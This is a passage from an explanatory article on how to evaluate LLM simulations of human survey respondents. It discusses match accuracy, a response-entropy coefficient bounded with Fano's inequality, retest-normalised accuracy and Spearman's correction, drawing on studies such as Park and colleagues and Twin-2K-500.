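The graduate student's distribution can produce a gap much larger than two points. The third model in the table of expected scores gives salary 0.39, stability 0.41 and interest 0.2. It is 0.11 away from the student's distribution and has an expected accuracy of 30%, while the point mass on salary is 0.5 away and has an expected accuracy of 50%. Accuracy puts the less faithful model ahead by 20 points because a modest shift of probability from salary to stability has changed which option comes first in the third model.

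How often this happens in a real test depends on the models. A model loses in this way only if it ranks the wrong option first, and on questions where a person strongly favours one answer, only a model with large errors would do so. The risk is greatest when a cautious model with roughly accurate probabilities is compared with an overconfident one that picks the modal answer slightly more often.

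### Signs in real data

In some experiments, the simulation with the best accuracy on individual answers has not been the one that best matched the human distribution of answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training two open models, using 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give a higher probability to the participant's recorded answer. In preference optimisation, it is given the recorded answer and a different one, such as the answer of another participant in the same experimental condition, and learns to favour the first. Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the match between the simulated and human distributions, but preference optimisation gave the best accuracy for individual answers. A researcher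 who compared the methods only on individual accuracy would have chosen the wrong one for estimating how a group responds.

Kolluri and colleagues measured accuracy by how far the prediction was from the recorded answer on the response scale, so near misses earned partial credit. Under this measure, a model can still gain an advantage by never varying its answer. Suppose someone answers 2, 4 or 6 on a seven-point scale, each a third of the time. A model that always predicts 4 is off by 1.33 points on average, while a faithful simulator, which also gives each answer a third of the time, is off by 1.78. Unlike this example, the study's human distributions describe groups of people and include lasting differences between them, because its personas contained only demographic facts.

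*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* offers a second comparison, at the level of groups. The study gave three models more and more facts about each person, on four topics. After each addition, it measured top-line accuracy for individuals and the distance between the simulated and real populations' answers. In 18 of the 69 steps (26%), one measure improved while the other got worse. In 12 of those 18, accuracy improved while the simulated population's answers moved further from the real population's.

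One of the 12 came from a question about immigration, when the share of available facts given to Qwen3-235B rose from 12.5% to 25%. Accuracy improved by about 9% in relative terms, but the share of simulated people who answered "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, further from the 31% of real respondents who chose it. The total variation distance rose from about 0.20 to 0.22. Most steps in the study showed no conflict, and some of the 18 conflicts may be chance, since many of the changes were only a few per cent.

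Accuracy and fidelity can also improve together. Researchers who study whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another have compared models' probabilities with the spread of labels chosen by human annotators. In 2020, Nie and colleagues found that better models were no closer to the human spread. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that among newer models, larger ones were closer, and the distance shrank steadily during training. Even so, every model remained much further from the annotators than groups of annotators were from one another. Accuracy does not mathematically guarantee fidelity, so whether the two rise together has to be measured for each set of models.

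Wang and colleagues argue against accuracy on mathematical grounds and do not test the argument in this way. They trained models on a new benchmark of survey questions and reported four measures of distance between distributions, but no match accuracy to compare them with.

### Three separate faults

Match accuracy has three faults with different causes. It is noisy because it relies on a single recorded answer, it is insensitive to everything but the top option, and it rewards simulations that never vary their answers.

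A recorded answer is noisy data because the person might have given a different one, so a good model can miss it and a bad one can match it. Collecting more answers reduces this noise, but with a fixed budget the researcher has to choose between asking more questions and repeating the same ones. Evaluators who use human raters face a similar choice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each of n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This makes sense if the score is a simple average, because adding documents averages out the differences between them as well as the random variation in each rating.

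*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached a different conclusion using simulations based on seven datasets. For a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible than collecting fewer per item on more items. Both results may be right, because the first study compared one rating with two, while this one tested up to 100. Both studies also concern whether repeating the evaluation would give the same result, and a backward ranking can be reproducible, as in the (0.51, 0.49) example, where each additional answer makes the result more reproducible.

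Removing noise by repeating one question can take many answers. Wang and colleagues prove that if a person is almost equally likely to choose any of K options, the number of repeated answers needed to tell which of two point-mass models is closer to them can grow in proportion to K². At that rate, going from four options to eight would quadruple the number. However, the proof uses two models that are almost equally far from the person, so the result describes the hardest comparisons. Distinguishing a good simulation from a poor one may take far fewer answers.

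The scoring rule ignores everything but the top option, and the benchmark built by Wang and colleagues shows that this can happen without any noise in the labels. They asked people to state how likely they were to choose each option, then took the option with the largest share as that person's single answer, with no random draw. If someone scored models against these labels, the faithful simulator would be right every time, apart from ties. So would a model that always predicted this modal answer but contained no information about how likely the person was to choose anything else.

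Asking the real student the job question a thousand times wouldn't help either if the researcher still counted matches with the model's top option, because the faithful simulator and the point mass on salary would each match about 500 of the answers. The repeated answers would be useful because the researcher could instead compare the model's probabilities with how often the student gave each answer.

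The scoring rule also rewards a model for never varying its answers, but only when the researcher scores sampled answers. If the researcher scores each model's top option instead, a model that always gives the most common human answer ties with a faithful simulator. With sampled answers, the unvarying model scores higher, and more data only makes that result more certain.

This fault matters more because simulations already tend to vary too little. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026) reviewed representative studies and found that most compared their simulations with human data, but fewer than half explicitly examined how much the simulated behaviour varied. Most of those that examined it found less variation than in human populations. In the retest by Park and colleagues, the simulations also changed their survey answers much less often than people did. If a developer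 made such a simulation vary as much as the people it represents, its sampled match accuracy would probably fall.

Researchers can fix both faults in the scoring rule without repeated interviews. Even with only one recorded answer per question, they can ask the model for probabilities and score them with a strictly proper rule, under which the true distribution has a better expected score than any other.

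## How the error grows as questions become more subjective

A simulation that always answers salary is at a distance of 0.5 from the graduate student's distribution of answers, but it would be only 0.05 away from that of a student who said salary 95% of the time. The error of a simulation that never varies its answers therefore depends on how much the person's answers vary. Wang and colleagues measure this variation with the subjectivity coefficient, and use it to argue that evaluating and training models on single answers works less well as people's answers vary more.

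### Entropy and the coefficient

The coefficient is a form of entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a distribution is. If someone gives an answer with probability p, its surprise is log(1/p), so rarer answers are more surprising. Entropy is the average surprise:

H = Σₖ pₖ log(1/pₖ).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. For the student, the surprise is 1 bit for salary, 1.74 bits for stability and 2.32 bits for interest. The entropy is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits.

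Entropy is 0 for someone who always gives the same answer. It is highest, at log K, for someone equally likely to give any of K answers. Dividing by this maximum gives the normalised coefficient,

s = H / log K,

which runs from 0 to 1 whatever the base of the logarithm. The student's coefficient is 1.49 / 1.58, or about 0.94.

Someone with a middling coefficient can still answer fairly consistently. On a two-option question, a person with a coefficient of 0.5 gives the same answer 89% of the time, and a person with a coefficient of 0.81 does so 75% of the time.

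### A minimum error for point-mass predictions

Wang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, from information theory, to relate the coefficient to the error of a point-mass prediction. Let e = 1 − p_max be the probability that a person does not give their modal answer. This is also the smallest possible total variation distance between a point-mass prediction and that person's answer distribution.

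Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the inequality by splitting the uncertainty into two parts. Suppose someone guesses the student's modal answer, salary, and then finds out what the student said. They first learn whether the guess was right. The uncertainty about that is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e, written h(e), which is at most log 2. If the guess was wrong, K − 1 options remain, and the uncertainty about which one the student chose is at most log(K − 1). Since this happens only a fraction e of the time,

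H ≤ h(e) + e log(K − 1).

Replacing h(e) with its maximum, log 2, and solving for e gives the bound for questions with at least three options:

1 − p_max ≥ (s log K − log 2) / log(K − 1).

The table compares this bound with the exact error of the best point-mass prediction.

| Response distribution | Coefficient s | Lower bound | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
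| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.1, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.42 | below 0 | 0.15 |

When a faithful simulator and one that always gives the most common human answer have the same top-option match accuracy, the bound also gives a minimum for the difference in fidelity between them.

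Wang and colleagues apply the bound mainly to training. They prove that if a model is flexible enough to fit every training example separately, training it on one recorded answer per person and question pushes all its probability onto that answer. That answer may not be the person's most likely one, so for the graduate student the expected error is 0.62, worse than the minimum of 0.5. This result applies to a model that memorises its training data. If the data contain many students the model can't tell apart, the best fit is the mix of answers those students gave.

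### Where the bound is loose

*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) presents h(e) + e log(K − 1), the bound in Fano's inequality, as the largest entropy possible for a given error e. A distribution reaches this maximum when all the options other than the most likely one are equally likely. The original inequality therefore gives an error of exactly 0.30 for (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The simplified bound gives 0.23 only because it replaces h(e) with log 2. For the graduate student, h(e) equals log 2, and the small remaining gap arises because stability and interest are not equally likely.

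The simplified bound is uninformative when the entropy is below log 2 (1 bit), because the bound is then negative and an error can't be. This happens for coefficients below 0.63 with three options, 0.5 with four and 0.3 with ten. For example, someone who gives the same answer to a four-option question 85% of the time has an entropy below 1 bit, but a simulation that puts all its probability on that answer still has an error of 0.15.

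With two options, the simplified formula cannot be used because log(K − 1) is zero. Fano's inequality then reduces to H ≤ h(e), and the two sides are equal because e is the probability of the less likely answer. The coefficient therefore determines the error exactly. The error is 0.11 when the coefficient is 0.5, and 0.5 when the coefficient is 1.

Wang and colleagues add that the bound is approximately s for large K, but K has to be very large for this to hold. When the coefficient s is 0.8, the bound is 0.38 with four options, 0.52 with ten and only 0.65 with a hundred.

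They also conclude that the more subjective the context, the larger the unavoidable error. With three or more options, this holds for the bound but not always for the error itself. In the table, the even split between two of four options has a coefficient of 0.50 and an error of 0.50, while (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a higher coefficient, 0.68, but a lower error, 0.30. The same problem arises in research on how much secret information a system leaks. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) cites a proof that ranking systems by Shannon entropy (the kind used here) is in general unrelated to ranking them by the error of the best guess.

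*A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) presents Fano's lower bound on the error alongside an upper bound by Kovalevskij, which implies that the error is at most half the entropy in bits. A coefficient near 0 therefore guarantees that some point-mass prediction is nearly faithful, while one near 1 rules this out. At intermediate values, the error can differ greatly between people with the same coefficient.

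### How many repeated answers a ranking needs

Wang and colleagues also use the coefficient to claim that ranking models reliably would require on the order of K^(2s) repeated answers per question. The formula leaves out an unknown constant factor, so it describes how the requirement grows but doesn't give a number for any particular survey. They prove it only for s = 1, the end of the scale where it gives the K² rate mentioned in the previous section.

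The proof uses two hypothetical people. One gives option 1 with probability 1/K + ε, option 2 with probability 1/K − ε and every other option with probability 1/K. The other has the probabilities of options 1 and 2 swapped. One model always predicts option 1 and the other always predicts option 2. Their true errors differ by only 2ε, and which model is better depends on which person is answering. Ranking the models correctly therefore means working out who gave the answers. Wang and colleagues make ε a small constant times K^(−3/2), so the two people become more alike as K grows.

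If the constant is 0.1 and there are four options, the first person's probabilities for options 1 and 2 are 0.2625 and 0.2375. It would take about 2,200 answers to identify the better model 95% of the time by counting which of the two options the person gives more often. With eight options, it would take about 8,700.

The number of answers needed to rank two models can depend far more on how close the models are than on the coefficient. If a person gives the models' predicted answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, ranking the models with 95% reliability takes roughly 2.7 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² answers. If those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05 on the eight-option question, and the other six options have 0.125 each, the coefficient is still 0.98, but about 30 answers are enough. If a person gives only two of the answers to a ten-option question, with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, the coefficient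 is just 0.30, but ranking a model that always predicts one of these answers against a model that always predicts the other would take about 27,000 answers.

The result concerns repeated answers to one question, so it does not rule out ranking models with a benchmark that combines evidence from thousands of questions. This works for the point-mass models in the proof, because a point mass's expected match accuracy is exactly 1 minus its distance from the person. It may not work for models that spread their probability over several answers. Suppose one point-mass model's average error is two percentage points lower than another's, and exactly one of them matches the recorded answer on 30% of questions. About 2,000 independent questions, with one recorded answer each, would then rank them correctly 95% of the time. A real benchmark would need more, because answers from the same person are not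 fully independent.

The result matters more to someone checking whether a simulation is right about one customer's answer to one question, because other questions may not help much with that.

Whether to collect more answers per question also depends on the measure used. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between a model that exactly reproduced the spread of human ratings and one with noise mixed into its probabilities. It fitted the simulations to real datasets on topics such as toxic comments and chatbot safety, and varied both the number of items and the number of ratings per item. For every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough to tell the models apart reliably on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient total almost always included more than 10 ratings per item. Measures that use the whole distribution, such as total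 variation distance, benefited more from extra ratings per item than those that use only the most common rating.

These budgets may be too small. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that significant results require more ratings when the analysis accounts for differences between raters, though it too favoured many ratings per item and measures sensitive to the distribution of ratings. In both studies, each item's ratings come from different people, so neither study shows how often to question the same person.

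### Variable answers and subjective questions

In everyday language, a question is subjective if its answer depends on someone's attitudes or preferences, and objective if the answer can be checked. The coefficient instead measures how much a person's answers vary.

A lifelong opponent of the death penalty might give the same answer in 99 interviews out of 100. Although the question is a matter of opinion, this person's coefficient on a two-option version would be only 0.08. Someone who has barely thought about the death penalty might have a coefficient near 1. The coefficient therefore depends on both the person and the question, and Wang and colleagues define it for each such pair. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reflects the same difference between people. It repeatedly presented participants with the same controversial moral scenarios and grouped the participants by how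 stable their answers were, with a separate group for those who never changed their answers.

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, SubjSim, contains a similar mismatch. They started with 5,964 items from established surveys and had a language model label each one objective or subjective in the everyday sense. After further screening and a manual review, they kept 100 subjective questions. All 100 are therefore matters of opinion, but their coefficients run from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

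Factual questions can also have high coefficients. In an experiment by Vul and Pashler, participants guessed the answers to questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later guessed again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. When the second guess came three weeks later, averaging reduced the mean squared error from 542 for the first guess to 447. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, replicated the effect both for immediate second guesses and for those made three weeks later. One would expect this if people draw their guesses from a range of plausible values. But participants were told to make their second guess different from their first, so the experiments don't measure how often people would change their answers unprompted.

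*Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) reports that when 72 forensic examiners re-assessed fingerprint comparisons for the FBI, they repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same source and 90% of their decisions that they did not, but only 68% of their "inconclusive" verdicts. An examiner's verdict on an unclear print can vary even though whether two prints match is a question of fact.

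Wang and colleagues place coding and mathematics near 0 on their scale. This is right if the target is the correct answer, but they define the coefficient using human responses. If a pupil answers 7 × 8 with 54 half the time and 56 the other half, the answers have as much entropy as a coin toss. A mathematics benchmark should mark 54 wrong, but a faithful simulation of the pupil should answer 54 half the time.

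When judging match accuracy, it is more useful to measure how much a person's answers to the same question vary than how subjective the question is. A single recorded answer is a good guide to the death-penalty opponent's view, but the pupil may well answer differently next time. The term "subjective" is misleading only if it leads researchers to reject match accuracy for every opinion question or trust it for every factual one.

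When the same formula is applied to a group's pooled answers, the result includes disagreement between people. If Ana always answers A and Ben always answers B, each has a coefficient of 0, but their pooled answers have a normalised entropy of 1. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) calculated this group entropy for each question. They compared 13 base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The extra training improved the simulation of group answers by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank as entropy rose, and above about 0.8 the extra training made the simulations worse. Hu and colleagues attribute part of this to instruction-trained models concentrating their probability on fewer answers.

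### The number and order of options

The coefficient depends on how many options the researcher lists, even if nobody chooses the extra ones. Someone who divides their answers evenly between two options has a coefficient of 1. Adding one option that they never choose lowers it to 0.63, and adding eight instead of one lowers it to 0.30. The person's behaviour and the error of the best point-mass prediction stay the same. Comparing coefficients between questions with different numbers of options therefore needs care.

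The coefficient does not depend on the order of the options. If one person's answers on a five-point scale are split evenly between "strongly agree" and "agree", and another's between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", both have a coefficient of 0.43, though the second person's answers are much further apart. Total variation distance has the same limitation. A prediction that puts all its probability on "strongly agree" is at a distance of 0.5 from each person's distribution, but in scale points it misses by an average of 0.5 for the first person and 2 for the second.

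Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding questions with ordered options from SubjSim, arguing that such scales require additional assumptions about measurement. They therefore did not test the coefficient on agree–disagree scales.

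## Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency

If a participant changes one survey answer in five when asked again, a simulation that matches 70% of their recorded answers may be doing better than it seems. Normalised accuracy is an attempt to allow for this. It divides the simulation's match accuracy by the person's own retest agreement:

normalised accuracy = match accuracy / retest agreement.

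If a participant repeats 80% of their answers two weeks later and their simulation matches 70% of the original answers, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. A ratio of 1 means the simulation matches the participant's original answers as often as the participant repeats them.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made normalised accuracy the main measure in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of their study of 1,052 U.S. adults. They reasoned that the chance of simulating someone's answers correctly depends on how consistent those answers are.

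Their later data support this reasoning. The simulations were least accurate for participants who had not finished high school or whose household income was under $10,000, and these participants also changed their answers most. With personas that combined the interview and survey answers, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. Participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points between education groups. A researcher who looked only at raw accuracy might blame the model for a gap that reflects how consistently people in each group answer.

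The pattern is similar across questions. Park and colleagues sorted 121 questions into thirds, using published estimates of how stable people's opinions on them are over two years. In the least stable third, participants repeated 74.6% of their answers and the combined simulation matched 68.8%. In the most stable third, the figures were 81.7% and 74.7%. Dividing the simulation's accuracy by the participants' consistency gives about 0.92 in both cases, although the raw accuracy scores are six points apart.

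### The 85% headline and the newer figures

The 2024 version reported that the interview-based simulations replicated participants' survey responses 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves. The simulations, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched 68.85% of answers to 177 questions, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Demographic personas had a normalised accuracy of 71%.

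Park and colleagues later removed 27 questions that nearly duplicated something the interviewer had asked. On the remaining 150, GPT-4o's interview score is 65.6% and its normalised accuracy is 0.83. They then reran every simulation with Claude Opus 5.5 and also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions.

| Information about the participant | Match accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
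|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview and other survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | not reported |
| *Participants' own retest* | *79.5%* | |

The fine-tuned model's lead depends on training that included other people's answers to the test questions. Without that training, Qwen scored 69.0% with the same personas. The other simulations had no such examples, so their scores are closer to what a researcher could achieve on a new question.

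Dividing 69.4 by 79.5 gives 0.87. Park and colleagues get 0.88 because they calculate the ratio for each participant and then average the ratios, which gives extra weight to inconsistent people. For example, if two simulations both score 70% and the participants' retest agreements are 90% and 60%, the ratios are 0.78 and 1.17, with an average of 0.97. Dividing the average accuracy by the average agreement would give 0.93.

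The scale also starts well above zero, because random guessing gets 44% of the retest figure. Always predicting the sample's most common answer gets 75%. Demographic personas get 77%, which is barely better, though calling them "77% as accurate as the participants themselves" makes them sound impressive.

On 67 questions about politics and voting, the combined simulation matched 71% of participants' answers, and participants repeated 78% of their own, a ratio of 0.91. Using Cohen's kappa, which removes chance agreement, lowers the ratio to 0.73, with kappas of 0.41 for the simulation and 0.56 for the participants. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy first, beside the retest figure, because they consider that clearer.

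### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

A simulation can match people's answers more often than they repeat those answers themselves, so a normalised accuracy of 1 is not a perfect score. This is possible because a retest compares two answers that can both vary, while a simulation's test compares one such answer with a prediction that can stay fixed.

Two independent answers from the graduate student agree 38% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). A model that always predicts salary is right 50% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.50 / 0.38, or 1.32.

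A faithful simulator that samples its answers gets a normalised accuracy of exactly 1. So the measure allows for the noise in a single recorded answer but still rewards a simulation for never varying its answers. This matters for the Opus simulations, which almost always repeat their answers when run again.

Some real scores have gone above 1. In the GPT-4o analysis, the interview-based simulations matched 83% of participants' answers about whether they had a supervisor at work, about 5% more often than participants repeated those answers. On marital status they matched 97%, about 2% more often than participants did. A likely reason is that participants sometimes click the wrong answer. A slip on either occasion can make a participant's two answers differ, but only a slip on the first can spoil the simulation's match. If the interview makes it clear that someone is married, the model can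 match their first answer more reliably than they do on the retest.

### How high the ceiling could be

The highest possible match accuracy is the average, across people and questions, of p_max, the probability that a person gives their most likely answer. Retest agreement doesn't determine this average, but it limits the values the average can take if a person's two answers to a question are independent draws from an unchanged distribution.

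Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes/no question with probability m. They repeat an answer if they say the usual thing twice or the unusual thing twice, so their retest agreement is

r = m² + (1 − m)², which gives m = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

Participants repeated 88.4% of their answers to the 52 yes/no questions. If everyone were equally consistent on every question, the formula would give m = (1 + √0.768) / 2, or about 0.938. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would then match about 93.8% of the recorded answers.

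At the other extreme, every answer is either fixed or a coin toss. Fixed answers always agree on retest and coin tosses agree half the time, so 88.4% agreement requires 76.8% fixed answers and 23.2% coin tosses. The best possible model correctly predicts all the fixed answers and half the coin tosses, which gives 76.8 + 11.6 = 88.4%. The ceiling equals retest agreement only in this case.

Every other mixture falls within these limits. On a graph of m against r, the formula traces a curve from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) that bulges above the straight line between those points. Each person's answer to each question is a point on the curve, and the average of these points must lie between the line, which gives 88.4%, and the curve, which gives 93.8%.

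For questions with more than two options, the ceiling lies between r and √r. The upper limit is √r because the square of p_max is one of the terms in the sum of squares, so p_max can't be more than the square root of that sum. The table applies these limits to the results from Park and colleagues, using the tighter formula for yes/no questions.

| Questions | Interview and survey answers | Fine-tuned model | Retest | Possible ceiling |
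|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered options (80) | 63.3% | 65.8% | 72.3% | 72.3–85.0% |
| Yes/no (52) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 88.4% | 88.4–93.8% |
| Unordered options (18) | 83.1% | 85.7% | 86.0% | 86.0–92.7% |
| All 150 | 72.8% | 75.2% | 79.5% | 79.5–89.2% |

On the yes/no questions, the fine-tuned model is 2.3 points below retest agreement but could be as much as 7.7 points below the ceiling. Over all 150 questions, Park and colleagues calculate that fine-tuning closed about 35% of the gap between the combined simulation and participants' retest. If the ceiling were at the top of its range, fine-tuning would have closed about 15% of the gap.

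For unordered options, the model's 85.7% is 99.7% of the retest figure, so it made about as many mismatches as participants did. That result would be nearly perfect if every unstable answer were an even toss-up between some of the options. But if everyone has a usual answer to each question and gives it about 92.7% of the time, the model would have to name the wrong usual answer about 8% of the time to score only 85.7%. Two waves of data can't show which of these is closer to the truth, so the model's mismatches could come from real errors about people, while participants' mismatches came from wavering and slips.

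### Memory, changes of mind and shared occasions

The calculation assumes that the second answer is a fresh draw. If participants remember some of their first answers and repeat them, retest agreement is too high. Suppose they repeated remembered answers on a quarter of the yes/no questions and answered the rest afresh. The fresh answers would have to match the first ones 84.5% of the time to produce 88.4% agreement overall. The true ceiling would then lie between 84.5% and 91.6%, so the retest agreement of 88.4% could be above it.

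Real changes of mind have the opposite effect. Someone who supported a policy in June and opposed it in July lowers the retest figure, but the change didn't make their June answer any harder to predict. Dividing accuracy by the lower figure makes the simulation look better than it is.

Correlations between the two waves are mostly higher than published reliability estimates. Park and colleagues therefore think their retest, if anything, overstates how predictable one answer is, which makes it a demanding standard for the simulations. But comparing two noisy answers understates how accurate a steady prediction could be. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger or smaller than the effect of memory.

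The balance probably also differs by topic. For questions about gender and family, the two-week correlation averaged 0.75, compared with a published reliability of 0.57. For confidence in the leaders of institutions, the figures were 0.75 and 0.61. But for two questions about family origins, the two-week correlation was only 0.85, compared with 0.98. Slips are the most likely explanation for that gap. Using a single divisor for the whole survey hides these differences.

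The timing of the persona data matters too. The survey answers that Park and colleagues gave the model came from the same session as the answers it had to predict, so a passing mood could have influenced both. When they scored the combined simulation against participants' second set of answers, its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. The interview-based simulation's accuracy fell less, from 69.4% to 68.5%, and the demographic simulation's hardly changed. Small changes of opinion between the two sets of answers could also have contributed to the drop.

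Scoring against the second wave gives a cleaner comparison with people, because the simulation and the participant's own first answer are both predictions of the same later answer. The simulation matched that answer 70.7% of the time, and the first answer matched it 79.5% of the time.

### Correcting correlations

Psychologists have long had a correction for noisy measurements, but it applies to correlations. Noise weakens the correlation between two measures, and Spearman's correction estimates how strong it would be without the noise:

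corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy).

Here r_xy is the correlation between the simulations' and participants' answers, r_xx is the correlation between answers from two runs of the simulation, and r_yy is the correlation between participants' answers in the two waves.

The correction uses a square root for the same reason that retest agreement is not a ceiling. A retest compares two noisy sets of answers, but a perfect measure of participants' steady opinions would add no noise of its own. If the two sets correlate at 0.76, that measure would correlate with either set at √0.76, or 0.87. The 2024 version of the study overcorrected by dividing the simulation's correlation by participants' retest correlation without taking the square root.

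Park and colleagues apply Spearman's correction to their newer simulations. They use latent correlations for survey questions with ordered or yes/no answers. These correlations treat each answer as a coarse measure of an underlying opinion that varies continuously. The table shows the results for the interview-based simulations.

| Correlation across people | Raw | Corrected | Participants' retest |
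|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with ordered options | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Yes/no survey questions | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Numerical survey questions | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Big Five personality traits | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Choices within each economic game | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Adding survey answers to the persona raises the corrected figures to 0.74 for ordered options and 0.82 for yes/no questions. The benchmark for these figures is 1, not the retest column, because the correction already allows for participants' inconsistency. A correlation of 0.82 accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in people's steady positions (0.82² = 0.67), so the result is less impressive than it looks from a normalised accuracy of 0.92.

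The two methods can give very different results on the same data. For each participant, Park and colleagues also correlated the five simulated personality scores with the five real ones. With the combined persona, this correlation averaged 0.86, and Spearman's correction raised it to 0.88. Dividing each person's correlation by their own retest correlation and averaging the ratios gave 1.00. Such ratios are unstable because a person's ratio can be huge when their retest correlation is close to zero. In the 2024 version, the average ratio for personality was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 1.88.

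Spearman's correction assumes that errors in the two waves are independent, so it is too small when people remember their earlier answers and too large when they have really changed. Correlations also ignore constant shifts. Interview-based and survey-based simulations recovered the pattern of people's traits about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.82, but the interview-based scores were off by 0.57 points on a five-point scale and the survey-based ones by 0.49. As Park and colleagues note, match accuracy has no equivalent correction, so they had to switch to correlations to use Spearman's.

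Correcting for the simulation's own noise can also change which model looks better. GPT-4o's interview-based simulations repeated 79% of their survey answers when run again, while the participants themselves repeated 81%. Opus was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o on the survey, but the two models were indistinguishable after correction for unreliability in both the participants' and the simulations' answers. Some of Opus's advantage in match accuracy may therefore have come from more consistent answers rather than better knowledge of the participants.

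*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* uses human consistency as a target for simulations instead of dividing accuracy by it. It divides the simulation's retest correlation by people's and counts departures from 1 in either direction as errors. On a survey that people retook after ten days, common ways of making simulated people more diverse, such as sampling more randomly, left one model at 33–59% of human reliability. A method that gave each simulated person lasting views of their own reached 95%. Unlike normalised accuracy, this ratio measures whether simulated people change their answers as much as real people do, but it can't show whether each simulated person's answers match those of the real person they represent.

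### The same ratio from a different kind of accuracy

*Twin-2K-500* also compares the accuracy of simulations with people's own retest accuracy. Its 2,058 participants answered 500 questions in three waves, then repeated 88 of them in a fourth, two to four weeks after first answering them. The 88 questions covered 16 classic experiments on judgement and a study of whether people would buy products at given prices. Participants' retest accuracy averaged 81.72%, and simulations built from their other answers scored 71.72%. The reported ratio is 87.67%, close to the 0.88 that Park and colleagues found for interviews.

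*Twin-2K-500* describes its retest figure as in line with the one in the 2024 study, which was 81.25%. But the two studies define accuracy differently. Park and colleagues count only exact matches on the General Social Survey. *Twin-2K-500* does this for questions with two options, but otherwise gives partial credit for being close:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − recorded answer| / range of possible answers.

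Suppose a participant answers 5 on a seven-point scale, then 6 on the retest, and the simulation predicts 3. With exact matching, both the retest and the simulation score 0. With the distance formula, the retest scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 and the simulation scores 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, a ratio of 0.80.

Partial credit also raises the score for guessing. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a random guess is exactly right 20% of the time but has an average distance-based accuracy of 60%. Random guessing scored 59.17% in *Twin-2K-500*, compared with 35.2% in the newer analysis by Park and colleagues.

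| | Random guessing | Simulation | Human retest | Simulation / retest | Share of the way from guessing to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twin-2K-500* | 59.2% | 71.7% | 81.7% | 0.88 | 56% |
| Park and colleagues, interview | 35.2% | 69.4% | 79.5% | 0.87 | 77% |

The ratios are nearly equal, but the simulation in *Twin-2K-500* covers just over half the distance from random guessing to human retest, while the interview-based one covers about three-quarters. Even this rescaling doesn't make the studies fully comparable, because the tasks differ and *Twin-2K-500* gives each of its 17 tasks equal weight, so one question about a gamble counts as much as 40 decisions about buying products.

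Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, show how lenient the distance-based score can be. They repeated the *Twin-2K-500* test with six other models, whose accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Dividing by the human retest figure would give respectable scores of 0.83 to 0.88. Yet most correlations between simulated and real answers to the same item were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce. A simulation can stay fairly close to everyone's answers by predicting near the middle, even if it predicts poorly who will answer high or low.

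## Scoring stated probabilities against single answers

Wang and colleagues argue that one recorded answer carries too little information about a varied response distribution, and that datasets with one answer per person and question therefore can't be used to evaluate distributions. Weather forecasters face the same problem. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, it either rains that day or it doesn't, and that one outcome isn't enough to judge the forecast. Over many days, though, the forecaster whose probabilities are right will do better on a suitable score.

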